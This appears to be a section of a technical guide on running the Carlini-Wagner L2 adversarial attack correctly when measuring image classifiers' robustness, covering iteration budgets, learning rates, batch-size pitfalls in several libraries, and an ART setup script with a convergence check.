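The earlier linear example, with its boundary at a distance of 0.5, shows by how much. Before the boundary, the objective pulls the image towards a distance of c. With ART's default learning rate and five doublings, the longest possible step is 0.32 times the gradient. If s is the slope of the pixel values with respect to w, one iteration can move the image by at most:

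0.32 × s² × 2(c − d) = 0.64 s² (c − d)

where d is the current distance. After N iterations the image has covered this share of the distance c:

1 − (1 − 0.64 s²)ᴺ

Ten iterations cover 82% of the distance for mid-grey pixels (s = 0.5), 19% for pixels with a value of 0.1 (s = 0.18), and less than 6% for pixels with a value of 0.05. The attack therefore needs a larger c to reach the boundary. The table assumes that all the pixels that matter have the same value and that the slope stays constant.

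| Pixel value | Smallest working c, 10 iterations | ART's default search | Smallest working c, 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | first succeeds in step 7, at c = 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | first succeeds in step 10, at c = 5.12 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 8.9 | fails | 1.1 |

In the second row, the search succeeds only in its last step, so it has no steps left to lower c again. In the third row, it never succeeds, so an image with an adversarial example at distance 0.5 counts as robust at every bound. With 100 iterations per search step, ART would find an adversarial example in all three cases. These numbers are calculated for a linear model and will differ on a real network.

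There is little published evidence on how ART's ten iterations affect real results. The Infosys paper *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* reports running the attack on 100 images of bone fractures, once with ART's defaults and once with the altered settings described earlier, which keep the ten iterations. It gives a single success rate of 83% without saying which run produced it, so readers can't tell what effect the altered settings had.

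The Carlini and Wagner attack's 83% success rate is lower than expected. The network had no defence and the attack had no distance bound, so it should have succeeded on practically every image. DeepFool, which also has no bound, succeeded on 99 of 100 images, and one-step FGSM on 95. The 83% has a margin of error of about seven points, which is too small to explain the shortfall. The attack may have stopped too soon, but other causes are possible, such as a model that returns probabilities instead of logits.

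### The learning rate

With Adam, w can move a distance of roughly the learning rate times the number of iterations. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 would therefore bring a black pixel to mid-grey in about 73 iterations instead of 725. But Carlini notes in the code's comments that larger values "converge faster to less accurate results".

A high learning rate makes the search less precise. At 0.2, the default in ARES, the first iteration changes a mid-grey value by about 0.1 and moves a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 5.5, although an adversarial example may be only 0.15 away. Later steps are shorter because successive gradients near the boundary partly cancel, but they still scale with the learning rate. The attack keeps the closest successful image it has found, which limits the effect of overshooting, but it can still miss a close adversarial example if it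 steps past it each time.

The best learning rate therefore depends on the number of iterations and on the images. Rony and colleagues searched for it when they tested the CW attack with a budget of 100 updates per image. They tried five learning rates from 0.01 to 1 and seven values of c from 0.001 to 1,000, and kept the combination with the lowest median distance in targeted attacks. *Supplementary material for Decoupling Direction and Norm* lists the winners:

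| Dataset | One run of 100 iterations | Four search steps of 25 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | learning rate 0.1, c = 1 | learning rate 0.5, first c = 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | learning rate 0.01, c = 0.1 | learning rate 0.01, first c = 0.1 |
| ImageNet | learning rate 0.01, c = 1 | learning rate 0.01, first c = 10 |

The MNIST values agree with the arithmetic for black pixels, which need w to move by 7.25. A hundred iterations at 0.1 can move w by about 10, and 25 iterations at 0.5 can move it by about 12.5. The next lower learning rates tested would have allowed only 5 and 2.5, respectively. On the two photograph datasets, where the attack's first step is too large, the lowest learning rate tested always worked best, so an even lower one might have done better.

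In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), the learning rate sets only the first step length that the line search tries, so a high value is much less risky than with Adam. ART's documentation nevertheless describes smaller values as giving better results but converging more slowly, much as Carlini does for Adam. With ten iterations, a smaller value mostly lowers the limit on how far the image can move. In the linear example with pixel values of 0.05, raising ART's learning rate to 0.1 lowers the smallest working c from 8.9 to 1.1, almost exactly as much as raising the iterations to 100 does.

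### What a hundred updates miss

Rony and colleagues compared these two tuned short runs with a full run of 9 search steps, each with 10,000 iterations. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset on undefended networks. The table gives the median distances for untargeted attacks.

| Dataset | 4 × 25 | 1 × 100 | 9 × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.74 | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 0.162 | 0.145 |
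| ImageNet | 1.34 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

All three versions succeeded on at least 99.4% of the images, so checking the success rate would not reveal the short runs' errors in accuracy. The median distances show some of these errors, because half of all images have a distance at least as large as the median. On MNIST, the full run leaves the network with 42.1% accuracy at a bound of 1.5. Both short runs have medians above 1.5, so they would have reported at least 50% accuracy. On ImageNet at a bound of 0.5, the full run breaks at least half of the images, while each short run breaks at most half.

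On CIFAR-10 the short runs did almost as well as the full one. The median distances are all far below the bound of 0.5, so differences between them hardly affect the accuracy at that bound. On a robust network, more distances lie close to the bound, and the same relative error would change the result for more images. An evaluator who tests only an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at this bound could therefore conclude too soon that 100 updates are enough.

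The targeted attacks exposed larger failures. For MNIST, the table shows the average over all nine wrong classes and the result for the hardest class. The mean distances include only successful attacks.

| Budget | Success, all classes | Mean distance | Success, hardest class | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 25 | 96.1% | 2.83 | 69.9% | 5.01 |
| 1 × 100 | 86.9% | 2.09 | 31.7% | 2.61 |
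| 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 1.95 | 100% | 2.54 |

For the hardest class, the single run of 100 iterations has nearly the same mean distance as the full run (2.61 against 2.54), but it failed on more than two thirds of the images. The run with four short search steps has almost twice the mean distance but succeeded more than twice as often as the single run. Ranking the two short runs by mean distance alone would therefore put the less successful one first.

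With a budget of 100 updates on MNIST, the attack succeeded more often when it searched for c, but it found shorter distances with a longer run at one value of c. The search may not be the only cause of these differences, because the two versions also used different learning rates. The pattern was the same but much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the success rates for the hardest class were 98.7% with four search steps and 95.8% with one run.

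These results probably make short runs look more effective than they would be with untuned settings. Rony and colleagues tuned the learning rate and c for each dataset, whereas an evaluator who lowers only the iteration count keeps settings meant for much longer searches. Short runs are still appealing because they are much faster. On a single graphics card, the full attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures took more than 35 hours, while 100 iterations took about five minutes.

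### The first c and the number of search steps

If the first c is too low, the attack can run out of search steps before it succeeds. If it is too high, the attack succeeds but can finish with a c well above what the image needs. Suppose an image needs c = 0.5. Starting from 0.001, Carlini's code tries 0.01, 0.1 and then 1, so it first succeeds in the fourth search step. With only three steps, the attack fails. Starting from 100, it succeeds at once and halves c after each success. By the fifth step c is still 6.25, and it takes nine steps to get below 0.5.

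The first problem shows up as a low success rate, which the evaluator will notice. The second leaves the success rate at 100%, but the distances are likely to be too large, as Carlini and Wagner found on MNIST with a fixed c. It follows from the algorithm that the same error remains when the search has too few steps to lower c enough.

The ImageNet setting with four search steps, for example, started at c = 10, so the lowest value it could try was 1.25, even if every step succeeded. The single run used c = 1 throughout and had a median distance of 0.96, compared with 1.34 for the four-step search, though the shorter search steps must also have contributed to the difference.

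Extra search steps are most useful after the first success, when each one halves the range between the highest failed c and the lowest successful one. In the example that starts from 0.001, that range is 0.1 to 1 at the first success, and the five steps left in a search of nine narrow it to a width of about 0.03.

Too few iterations can also make the search raise c unnecessarily. If a search step runs out of iterations before it reaches the boundary, Carlini's code proceeds as if c were too small. It makes that c the lower limit and never tries a smaller one. With Adam, raising c often doesn't help because the updates stay about the same size, so later search steps may fail in the same way. In ART, a larger c does make the updates larger, so the search may succeed, but at a c well above what a longer run would have needed, as in the example with pixel values of 0.1. When the number of iterations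 is very low, adding search steps doesn't correct the underlying problem in either library, which is the shortage of iterations.

### Confidence and early abort

Any confidence κ above 0 makes the attack look for an adversarial example beyond the nearest one. In a linear model with gap G and gradient length L, the required distance is:

d = (G + κ) / L

With G = 1 and L = 2, raising κ from 0 to 1 increases the distance from 0.5 to 1. At a bound of 0.75, the image counts as broken with κ = 0 but robust with κ = 1.

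The effect of κ depends on the scale of the logits. If a model's logits are ten times as large, G becomes 10 and L becomes 20. The same κ of 1 then increases the distance only from 0.5 to 0.55. Two models that make identical predictions can therefore have different accuracies under the same attack when κ is above 0.

In Carlini's code, early abort checks the loss at intervals of a tenth of the allowed iterations. It ends the current search step unless the loss has fallen by at least 0.01% since the previous check. Lowering the number of iterations moves the checks closer together, which can end the step too soon.

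Suppose an image's correct class leads by 5 logits, and the only useful changes are to 600 black pixels, each of which closes the gap by 0.1 if it turns white. The boundary is at a distance of about 2, where each of these pixels has a value of 0.08. With 10,000 iterations and a large enough c, the code first checks the loss for progress after 1,000, when the pixels have had time to brighten. With 1,000 iterations, it first checks after 100, when the pixels are still almost black and the loss has fallen by less than 0.01%. It then ends the search step and records a failure, although the remaining 900 iterations would have been enough to reach the boundary.

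On real digits, the grey edges of the strokes can change earlier and keep the loss falling, so the early-stopping rule will rarely fail this completely. In the full runs by Rony and colleagues, which used the rule, the attack still succeeded on every image. It computed an average of 54,007 gradients for MNIST, 36,009 for CIFAR-10 and 21,309 for ImageNet, of a possible 90,000, so the rule saved between 40% and 76% of the gradient computations. They didn't repeat the runs without it, so its effect on the distances is unknown.

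### Where full-length runs still fall short

Even a full run, with 9 search steps of 10,000 iterations each, doesn't always find the closest adversarial example. Rony and colleagues ran it on ordinary and adversarially trained networks alongside DeepFool and their own attack, DDN, and recorded the smallest distance that any of the three attacks found for each image. The bound in the table is 1.5 for MNIST and 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

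| Network | Accuracy under full CW run | Accuracy under all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 42.1% | 40.8% |
| MNIST, trained by Madry and colleagues | 73.0% | 67.3% |
| MNIST, trained with DDN | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained by Madry and colleagues | 57.1% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with DDN | 67.9% | 67.6% |

For five of the six networks, the CW figure was within 1.3 points of the combined figure. For the sixth, the MNIST network from Madry and colleagues, it was 5.7 points too high. Qian and Wegman also used an MNIST network from the same group, apparently the same one, and its accuracy was still falling after 100,000 iterations.

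## How batch size can change the result

A full run can take tens of thousands of gradient computations per image, so evaluators often attack many images at once on a graphics processor. The batch size is the number of images they attack together, and it should affect only the speed. Each image has its own change δ and trade-off constant c, and the smallest change that fools the model on one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

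For N images, the objective is a sum:

Σᵢ ( ‖δᵢ‖₂² + cᵢ · f(xᵢ + δᵢ) )

The first image's change, δ₁, appears only in that image's two terms, so its gradient is the same in a batch of one as in a batch of 128. Adam doesn't mix the images either, since it keeps separate averages for every variable. Carlini's code follows this design by summing both terms over the batch and storing one c per image, and its comments describe the batch size as the number of attacks to run simultaneously.

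Some implementations and some models break this independence. The same image can then get a different distance in a different batch.

### Averaging the loss instead of summing it

Programmers who train networks usually average the loss over the batch. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (Redgrave and Crum, 2023) points out that the cross-entropy functions in TensorFlow and PyTorch do this by default. Someone who writes an attack with the same habit can easily divide the loss by the batch size N, which Carlini's code doesn't do.

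Dividing the whole objective by the batch size N doesn't change which solution is best, but it makes every gradient N times smaller. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by N, so with 128 images, a rate of 0.01 is equivalent to about 0.00008.

A line search can only partly compensate for dividing the objective by the batch size. In the linear example with mid-grey pixels, ART's ten default iterations cover 82% of the distance to the point where the search settles. If ART divided its objective by 128, they would cover about 1%.

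Adam largely cancels the division by batch size, except when a gradient is close to or below Adam's constant of 10⁻⁸. For example, with c = 1, a black pixel that changes the logit gap by 0.1 per unit of brightness has a gradient of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ at the starting point in Carlini's code, and Adam's first step is 83% of the learning rate. Dividing the gradient by a batch size of 128 reduces that step to 4%, and the pixel needs more than a thousand extra iterations to start brightening. This could matter on MNIST, but few pixels in a photograph are that dark.

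Averaging only one of the two terms is a more serious mistake, because it changes the balance between them. If the code averages the misclassification term but sums the distances, each image's objective becomes:

‖δ‖₂² + (c / N) · f(x + δ)

If the code sums the distances over a batch of N images but averages the misclassification term, the attack runs with an effective c of c/N. If it averages the distances but sums the misclassification term, the effective c is c × N. The table shows both cases for a batch of 128. The last column applies to the linear example from earlier sections, where the attack needs an effective c of at least 0.5.

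| What the code averages | Effective c if the user sets 1 | Smallest setting that works |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both terms | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the misclassification term | 0.0078 | 64 |
| Only the distance term | 128 | 0.0039 |

If c were fixed at 1 and only the misclassification term were averaged over the batch, the attack would succeed on the linear example in a batch of one or two and fail in any larger batch. Attacking such images three at a time instead of one at a time would raise their measured robustness from 0% to 100%.

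A search over c partly compensates for the error. Carlini's search would first succeed in its sixth step instead of its fourth, leaving three steps to refine c instead of five. ART's default search would fail because it ends at c = 5.12, which is an effective 0.04 after division by 128.

Averaging only the distances causes the opposite problem. The attack succeeds easily, but a c that is far too large tends to produce longer distances.

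Splitting 10,000 images into batches of 128 leaves 16 in the last batch, so the effective c for those 16 differs by a factor of eight from the effective c for the other images. Their distances would then also depend on their position in the dataset.

The distance term is the easier of the two loss terms to average by accident in PyTorch, because the mean squared error function averages over every value in the batch by default. For a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, that means dividing by 393,216. Torchattacks uses this function but turns off the averaging and sums the squares itself.

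Torchattacks therefore sums both terms, like Carlini's code. ARES also sums them, as does AdverTorch, another PyTorch attack library (Royal Bank of Canada, *carlini_wagner.py*, 2018). ART's developers describe their algorithm for a single input, with its own c and line search. If ART's code follows that description, averaging can't affect the result.

### One stopping rule for the whole batch

Early abort makes each image's result depend on the others in its batch, even when the code sums both terms correctly. Carlini's code ends the search step for every image if the batch's total loss has not fallen by at least 0.01% since the last check.

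Suppose 127 images in a batch of 128 have settled at a distance of 0.5, so each contributes 0.25 to the total objective. The last image has an objective of 0.3, which is still falling by 0.002 between checks. If that image were attacked alone, its objective would need to fall by only 0.00003 for the search to continue. In the batch, the total is about 32 and has to fall by 0.0032, so the rule stops the search while the last image is still improving.

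A larger batch can make the attack weaker on some images, but it can also make it stronger on others. When a digit is attacked on its own, early abort may end a search step before the digit's black pixels start to brighten. In a batch, progress on other images can keep the step going long enough for that to happen.

The first check causes a separate problem. At the first iteration there is no earlier loss, so the code compares the total loss with 1,000,000. Suppose a batch holds 128 images, each with a logit gap of 8, and the attack has not yet succeeded on any of them. In the seventh search step c reaches 1,000, and the total is 128 × 1,000 × 8 = 1,024,000. The code ends the step after one update and counts it as a failure for every image. The eighth and ninth steps fail in the same way, so the search never properly tries any c above 100. A single image with the same gap would pass this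 check in all nine steps.

A few resistant images can also disrupt the search for the others in the batch. In the ninth step, two images with a gap of 8 and a c of 100,000 are enough to push the total over the limit. For images where it has already succeeded, the attack keeps its best result but loses its last chance to find a smaller perturbation. Ending an earlier step this way does more harm, because the code also raises the lower bound on c for those images. Defences that resist the attack on many images are the most likely to trigger this, so the error tends to make defences look stronger.

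AdverTorch also tests the batch's total loss, uses the same first threshold, and enables early abort by default. Its later checks are easier to pass because the total has to fall by only 0.0001%.

Torchattacks has the strictest version of the rule. With its default of 50 iterations, it checks the batch's total loss every five iterations and ends the whole attack if the loss has risen since the previous check. Any image on which the attack hasn't yet succeeded comes back unchanged.

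A batch of two images can show the effect. Between two checks, the first image's loss falls from 3 to 2, though the model still classifies it correctly. The second image started close to the boundary, and Adam's large first steps carried it too far, so its loss rises from 0.5 to 2. The total rises from 3.5 to 4, so the attack stops. The first image counts as robust, although its loss was still falling.

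The table compares four implementations.

| Implementation | Batch size | Early stopping | Can the user turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's code | a setting | on the batch's total loss | yes |
| AdverTorch | however many images the user passes in | on the batch's total loss | yes |
| Torchattacks | however many images the user passes in | on the batch's total loss | no |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | a setting | no such option | – |

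In AdverTorch and Torchattacks, batch size isn't one of the attack's settings, so a paper that lists every setting may still leave it out. It is usually the data loader's batch size, which the evaluator may have chosen only to fit the graphics card's memory. Torchattacks users who want to stop images from affecting one another have to pass them in one at a time or edit the code.

Version 2.1 of CleverHans also has early abort on by default for the CW attack, with a batch size of 1. Early abort is off by default for CleverHans's elastic net attack, which includes the CW attack as a special case. According to its documentation, stopping when the total loss starts to rise "greatly speeds up attack, but hurts performance, particularly on ImageNet". This description doesn't separate the effect of the batch from the general harm of stopping early.

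### When an image's logits depend on the batch

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each internal value and divide by a standard deviation. These layers compute the mean and standard deviation from the current batch in training mode, but use averages stored during training in evaluation mode. If the evaluator leaves the model in training mode, each image's logits depend on the rest of the batch.

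For example, suppose one internal value is 6 for a cat picture. If the batch has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 for this value, the layer outputs 1, but if the mean is 6, it outputs 0. The later layers then receive different numbers for the same picture, so the model may predict a different class.

Training mode also gives the attack the wrong gradients. Changing the first image shifts the batch mean, which changes the logits of all the other images, so the gradient for δ₁ includes effects on their losses too. The attack may find an adversarial example that fools the model only alongside the other images in its batch. If the evaluator then tests it in evaluation mode, the model may classify it correctly, and the evaluator will count the image as robust.

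Each pass in training mode normally also updates the stored averages, so a long attack can change the model it is supposed to measure. The CW class in AdverTorch calls the user's prediction function as it is, so the user has to switch the model to evaluation mode first with PyTorch's `model.eval()`. This also turns off dropout, which would otherwise make the logits random.

Rounding can make results depend on batch size even when the model and the attack code are correct. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch is larger. Because 32-bit floating-point numbers hold only about seven significant digits, a logit might come out as 4.100001 in one batch and 4.100002 in another.

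Rounding differences between batch sizes would hardly matter for most purposes, but with κ = 0 the CW attack returns images so close to the boundary that these differences can change the predicted class. An evaluator who runs the attack in batches of 128 and then tests the saved images one by one may find that a few are classified correctly again. Tiny differences can also build up over thousands of iterations and lead the search to a different local minimum. There is no reason to expect rounding to favour large or small batches, so its effect on accuracy over many images should be small.

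### Batches of the wrong shape

Some batching errors are easy to notice because they crash the program. According to a bug report on the CleverHans issue tracker, the attack in the TensorFlow 2 version splits the images into batches but not the labels. The report's example passes eight images and eight labels with a batch size of four, and the program stops with an error because the images and labels have different shapes. If the user supplies labels, the only way to avoid the error is to set the batch size to the total number of images.

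Leaving out the labels also avoids the error, and it prevents another problem in untargeted attacks. According to another CleverHans bug report, this version ignores the user's choice between targeted and untargeted mode and runs a targeted attack whenever the user supplies labels. True labels would then become the targets, as under ART's old default, and the model would appear to keep its full accuracy.

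In a third report, a CleverHans user tried to attack ten colour images of 160 by 160 pixels at once, and the code crashed. The attack needs one constant c per image, but the code had created c as an array in the shape of the images, with one constant for each of their values. It couldn't multiply this array by the ten misclassification losses. The user had to attack images one at a time.

A batch of one image doesn't cause a crash, because TensorFlow can broadcast a single loss to an array of any shape. The multiplication then gives 76,800 products, one for each value in the image. If the code sums them, as Carlini's code sums its one product per image, the effective c is 76,800 times the user's setting. The attack would probably still succeed, but with distances that are too large.

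With greyscale images, the code wouldn't crash at any batch size, but each image's constant would multiply every other image's loss. If the code sums the products, the effective c would also grow with the batch size N.

In *Issue Running CW Attack with PyTorch*, christymarc reports three errors that stop the attack from running in the PyTorch version of CleverHans. The first is in the line that creates c, which is meant to produce a column of N constants. Multiplying that column by a column of N losses works, but multiplying it by a plain list of N losses produces an N × N table. Summing the table would multiply the effective c by N.

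Christymarc fixed all three errors locally but wasn't sure that the attack still worked as intended. Published results from this version may also come from copies that users repaired themselves, so the version number alone may not identify the code used to produce them.

Carlini's code fixes the shape of a batch in advance, so the number of images must be a multiple of the batch size. With 1,000 images, a batch size of 125 works, but a batch size of 128 leaves only 104 images for the last batch, and the program stops with an error.

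### A measured drop of nine points

Redgrave and Crum measured how much batch size can change an attack's success rate. They attacked four networks trained on ImageNet (InceptionV3, Xception, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) using ImageNetV2, a separate test set of 10,000 images. They generated adversarial examples in batches of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, and averaged the results of five runs.

The two fixed-budget attacks were PGD and the fast gradient method (FGM), which generalises FGSM to other distances. Both used cross-entropy loss. For L2 distance, the bound was 0.5, and PGD took 32 steps of about 0.03 each.

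When the loss was averaged over the batch, larger batches made the attacks less successful on all four networks. The success rate fell most for L2 PGD on InceptionV3, from 94.54% with single images to 85.47% with batches of 128. If the success rate counts all images, the same network's accuracy under attack rose from about 5.5% to 14.5%. When Redgrave and Crum summed the loss instead, larger batches did not lower the success rate, and the computation took no extra time.

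They attribute the drop to vanishing gradients, since averaging over more images makes each image's gradient smaller. But according to their own formula, the size of the gradient shouldn't matter. Each L2 step divides the gradient g by its length:

step = step size × g / ‖g‖₂

If averaging divides the gradient g by N, it also divides ‖g‖₂ by N, so g/‖g‖₂ stays the same. For L-infinity distance, the attack uses only the sign of each gradient value, which dividing by N doesn't change. In exact arithmetic, averaging would have no effect on either attack.

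Ordinary rounding is an unlikely explanation. All the batch sizes were powers of two, and dividing a binary number by a power of two causes no rounding error unless the result is too small to represent. For 32-bit numbers, that happens only below about 10⁻³⁸. It is much more likely with 16-bit numbers, where the smallest positive value is about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

A more likely cause is a small constant that many programs add to ‖g‖₂ to avoid dividing by zero. If this constant is 10⁻⁶ and an image's gradient has length 10⁻⁵, each step with a batch of one is 91% of its intended length. Averaging the loss over 128 images reduces the gradient's length to about 8 × 10⁻⁸, and each step is then only 7% of its intended length. Even if all 32 PGD steps pointed the same way, they would cover only about 0.07, far short of the 0.5 bound.

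Such a constant would mainly affect images that the model classifies very confidently, because their cross-entropy gradients are already tiny. It would also explain why the drop was larger for L2 than for L-infinity distance, where the attack doesn't divide by a length. But it can't explain the L-infinity drop, so it is at most part of the answer. Dividing by the length of the whole batch's gradient is another possible mistake, but summing the loss wouldn't have fixed it, so it doesn't fit the results.

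Redgrave and Crum also repeated the attacks with 16-bit numbers. The lower precision weakened the attacks at every batch size. In large batches, however, 16-bit attacks with a summed loss often had a higher success rate than 32-bit attacks with an averaged loss. This result supports their view that very small gradients are involved, but it doesn't show where in the calculation the information is lost.

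The experiment didn't test the CW attack, and its nine points can't be used to predict how much CW results would change. Versions of the CW attack that sum their losses don't have this problem, and the logit loss keeps a useful gradient where the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes. But the experiment shows that averaging the loss, an ordinary choice, can nearly triple a network's apparent accuracy under attack.

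### The cost of attacking one image at a time

A batch size of 1 avoids all interaction between images, and it is the default in Carlini's code and in Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. But it is slow, because it uses little of a graphics processor's parallel capacity. The CleverHans user whose batch of ten crashed reported about 45 seconds per image. At that speed, 1,000 images take 12.5 hours, and the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set take more than five days.

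The slow default can then affect the result indirectly, if evaluators save time by attacking fewer images or running fewer iterations. Using fewer images makes the result less precise. If the measured accuracy is 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points with 100 randomly chosen images and about three with 1,000. The measured accuracy may be too high or too low, and the evaluator can calculate and report the margin of error.

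Cutting the iterations almost always makes the model look more robust, and the evaluator can't tell by how much without running the longer attack. An evaluator short of time should therefore first raise the batch size, with early abort off if the library allows it, then use fewer images, and cut the iterations only as a last resort.

In ART, raising the batch size from 1 to 128 saves time, but each image still gets ten iterations per search step. The time saved improves the estimate only if the evaluator also raises `max_iter`.

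## Running the attack and checking the result

Few of the mistakes described so far produce an error message. The attack usually finishes and returns a plausible figure, so the evaluator has to check for them. The quick checks come first, because a long run gives no usable result if the model is in the wrong mode or the images are in the wrong pixel range.

### Before the first run

The evaluator first defines the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For the CW attack, the attacker usually wants any wrong class, has full access to the model, and can change the image up to a stated L2 distance, measured on pixel values from 0 to 1. If the model's designers claim robustness up to a certain distance, the test has to use that distance. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a defence is meant to hold up to an L2 distance of 1.5, so an adversarial example at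 a greater distance doesn't break it. It is best to choose the bound before seeing any distances, because it is easy to pick a flattering one afterwards.

A bound can also be too large to be a useful test. Carlini and colleagues note that on MNIST, the median L2 distance between a digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no model can be robust at that distance on most digits. Any CIFAR-10 picture can be turned uniformly mid-grey by changing each of its 3,072 values by at most 0.5, which is an L2 distance of at most 27.7. A model gives the same answer for all the resulting grey pictures because they are identical, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy at that bound can't exceed 10%.

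Next, the evaluator puts the model in evaluation mode, wraps it for the attack library and runs two quick tests on unchanged images. In the first, the evaluator classifies 100 images in one batch and then one at a time. The logits should agree to about six digits. Larger differences suggest that the model is still in training mode or contains randomness.

The second test is to measure accuracy through the wrapper. If a network with a known accuracy of 93% now scores 10%, the images are probably reaching it in the wrong form. Two conversions are easy to forget. ART's notebook *Feature Adversaries Attack in PyTorch* moves the colour channel of each image from the last position to the first, as PyTorch expects, and converts the values to 32-bit numbers.

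Accuracy on unchanged images doesn't reveal every mistake in the pixel range, because the attack also uses the range that the user declares. In ART this is the `clip_values` setting, which an example from the machine learning course site APXML sets to (0.0, 1.0) for MNIST. If the images run from 0 to 1 but the user declares 0 to 255, the model still classifies them correctly, but the attack can raise a white pixel above 1. It may then return impossible images at shorter distances, which makes the model look less robust than it is. If the images run from 0 to 255 but the user declares 0 to 1, arctanh is undefined for most pixel values, so the attack either fails or, if the library clips them first, works on nearly white images. Printing the smallest and largest values before and after the attack exposes both mistakes.

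The evaluator then checks that the attack receives logits, by looking at the model's outputs for a few images:

- If all the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, the model ends in softmax.
- If none is positive and their exponentials add up to 1, it ends in log-softmax, which is harmless with Carlini's formula but disables the attack in Torchattacks.
- Outputs that fit neither pattern are probably logits.

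The remedy for a model that outputs softmax probabilities is to remove the softmax layer. Taking the logarithm of the probabilities also restores the gaps between logits in theory, but it fails when the computer has already rounded a probability to 0. The attack did badly on probabilities in Carlini and Wagner's test of the loss f2. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021), switching a fixed-budget L-infinity attack from softmax outputs to logits cut a defensively distilled network's accuracy under attack from 95% to 1%.

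Pintor and colleagues propose six automatic tests for attacks that follow gradients. Two of them belong here because they don't require running the attack. Both use ten images, and one positive result is enough reason to stop and investigate.

The first test computes the gradient of the loss for each image and warns if the gradient is zero or the computation fails. The evaluator has to use the attack's loss, since a distilled network can have a zero gradient for cross-entropy and a useful one for the logit gap. If a component of the model, such as an image compression step, blocks the gradient, the usual remedy is to run it normally but compute gradients as if it left its input unchanged.

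The second test checks whether the loss changes erratically near the image. It draws 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 of the image and compares their losses with the loss at the image itself. If the average difference is 10% or more, a single gradient is unreliable, and the attack should average gradients over many random points or, for a randomised model, over many random draws.

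### Overriding ART's defaults

The untargeted attack suits an estimate of robust accuracy because any wrong class counts. It is also worth running the targeted attack on the pilot images, once for each wrong class, and keeping the shortest distance for each image. If this breaks more images within the bound than the untargeted attack does, the full run should also be targeted, which takes nine times as much compute on a ten-class dataset.

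The code below sets up an untargeted attack in ART on a CIFAR-10 model. `x` holds images with pixel values between 0 and 1, `y` holds their true classes as integers, and `mean` and `std` are the values used to normalise the images in training.

```python
import numpy as np
import torch.nn as nn
from art.attacks.evasion import CarliniL2Method
from art.estimators.classification import PyTorchClassifier

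model.eval()                        # the model must return logits
classifier = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=model,
    loss=nn.CrossEntropyLoss(),     # required, but not used by this attack
    input_shape=(3, 32, 32),
    nb_classes=10,
    clip_values=(0.0, 1.0),
    preprocessing=(mean, std),
)

attack = CarliniL2Method(
    classifier=classifier,
    targeted=False,
    confidence=0.0,
    binary_search_steps=20,         # default 10
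    max_iter=1000,                  # default 10
    initial_const=0.01,
    learning_rate=0.01,
    max_halving=5,
    max_doubling=5,
    batch_size=128,                 # default 1
)

correct = classifier.predict(x).argmax(axis=1) == y
x, y = x[correct], y[correct]
x_adv = attack.generate(x=x, y=y)

found = classifier.predict(x_adv).argmax(axis=1) != y
dist = np.linalg.norm((x_adv - x).reshape(len(x), -1), axis=1)
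dist[~found] = np.inf               # failures count as infinitely far
accuracy = correct.mean() * (dist > 0.5).mean()
```

The most important setting is `max_iter`. A value of 1,000, a hundred times the default, is only a starting point for the convergence test below.

With 20 search steps, c can rise from 0.01 to about 5,200, compared with 5.12 under the default. An image that needs a c of 32 first succeeds in the thirteenth step, when c reaches 41, which leaves seven steps to lower it. Together the two changes allow up to 20,000 gradient updates per image, 200 times as many as before, so a larger batch is almost unavoidable.

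The other attack settings match the current defaults. The script sets them explicitly so that a future change to the defaults won't affect it, as could have happened when the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) switched its default from targeted to untargeted. According to its documentation, ART also accepts one-hot labels (a row of zeros with a single 1 for each image), but the comparisons with `y` in this script need plain class numbers.

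The script attacks only the images that the model classifies correctly, then multiplies the result by the model's accuracy on unchanged images so that it applies to the whole sample. When an attack fails, ART returns the original image, which would give a distance of zero, so the script sets the distance to infinity.

### The pilot and the convergence test

A pilot on about 100 randomly chosen images shows whether the setup works and how long the attack takes. Carlini and colleagues recommend also attacking a similar model without the defence. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the attack should succeed on every image, at L2 distances around the mean of 0.15 that Rony and colleagues found. If it fails on some images or needs much larger distances, the setup is at fault, and the results for the defended model are not yet worth interpreting.

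The evaluator then doubles the number of iterations and attacks the same images again. Carlini and colleagues treat a higher success rate as a sign that the first run was too short, and they suggest plotting success against iterations until the curve levels off. An attack without a bound can reach 100% success long before the distances are short, so the evaluator plots accuracy at the chosen bound and the median distance instead.

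Comparing the two runs image by image is more sensitive than comparing two percentages. Both runs use the same images, so each newly broken image is a real correction to the earlier result, even when the drop in the percentage is small enough that an evaluator might attribute it to chance. For example, Qian and Wegman measured a decline on an adversarially trained MNIST network of less than two points per doubling on average between 10,000 and 100,000 iterations, or about two images in a pilot of 100.

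A reasonable rule is to stop when a doubling breaks no more images within the bound and shortens the median distance by less than 1%. A final run with ten times as many iterations guards against a slow decline like the one above. This run needs to include only the images that have survived at the bound, because the others can't lower the accuracy any further.

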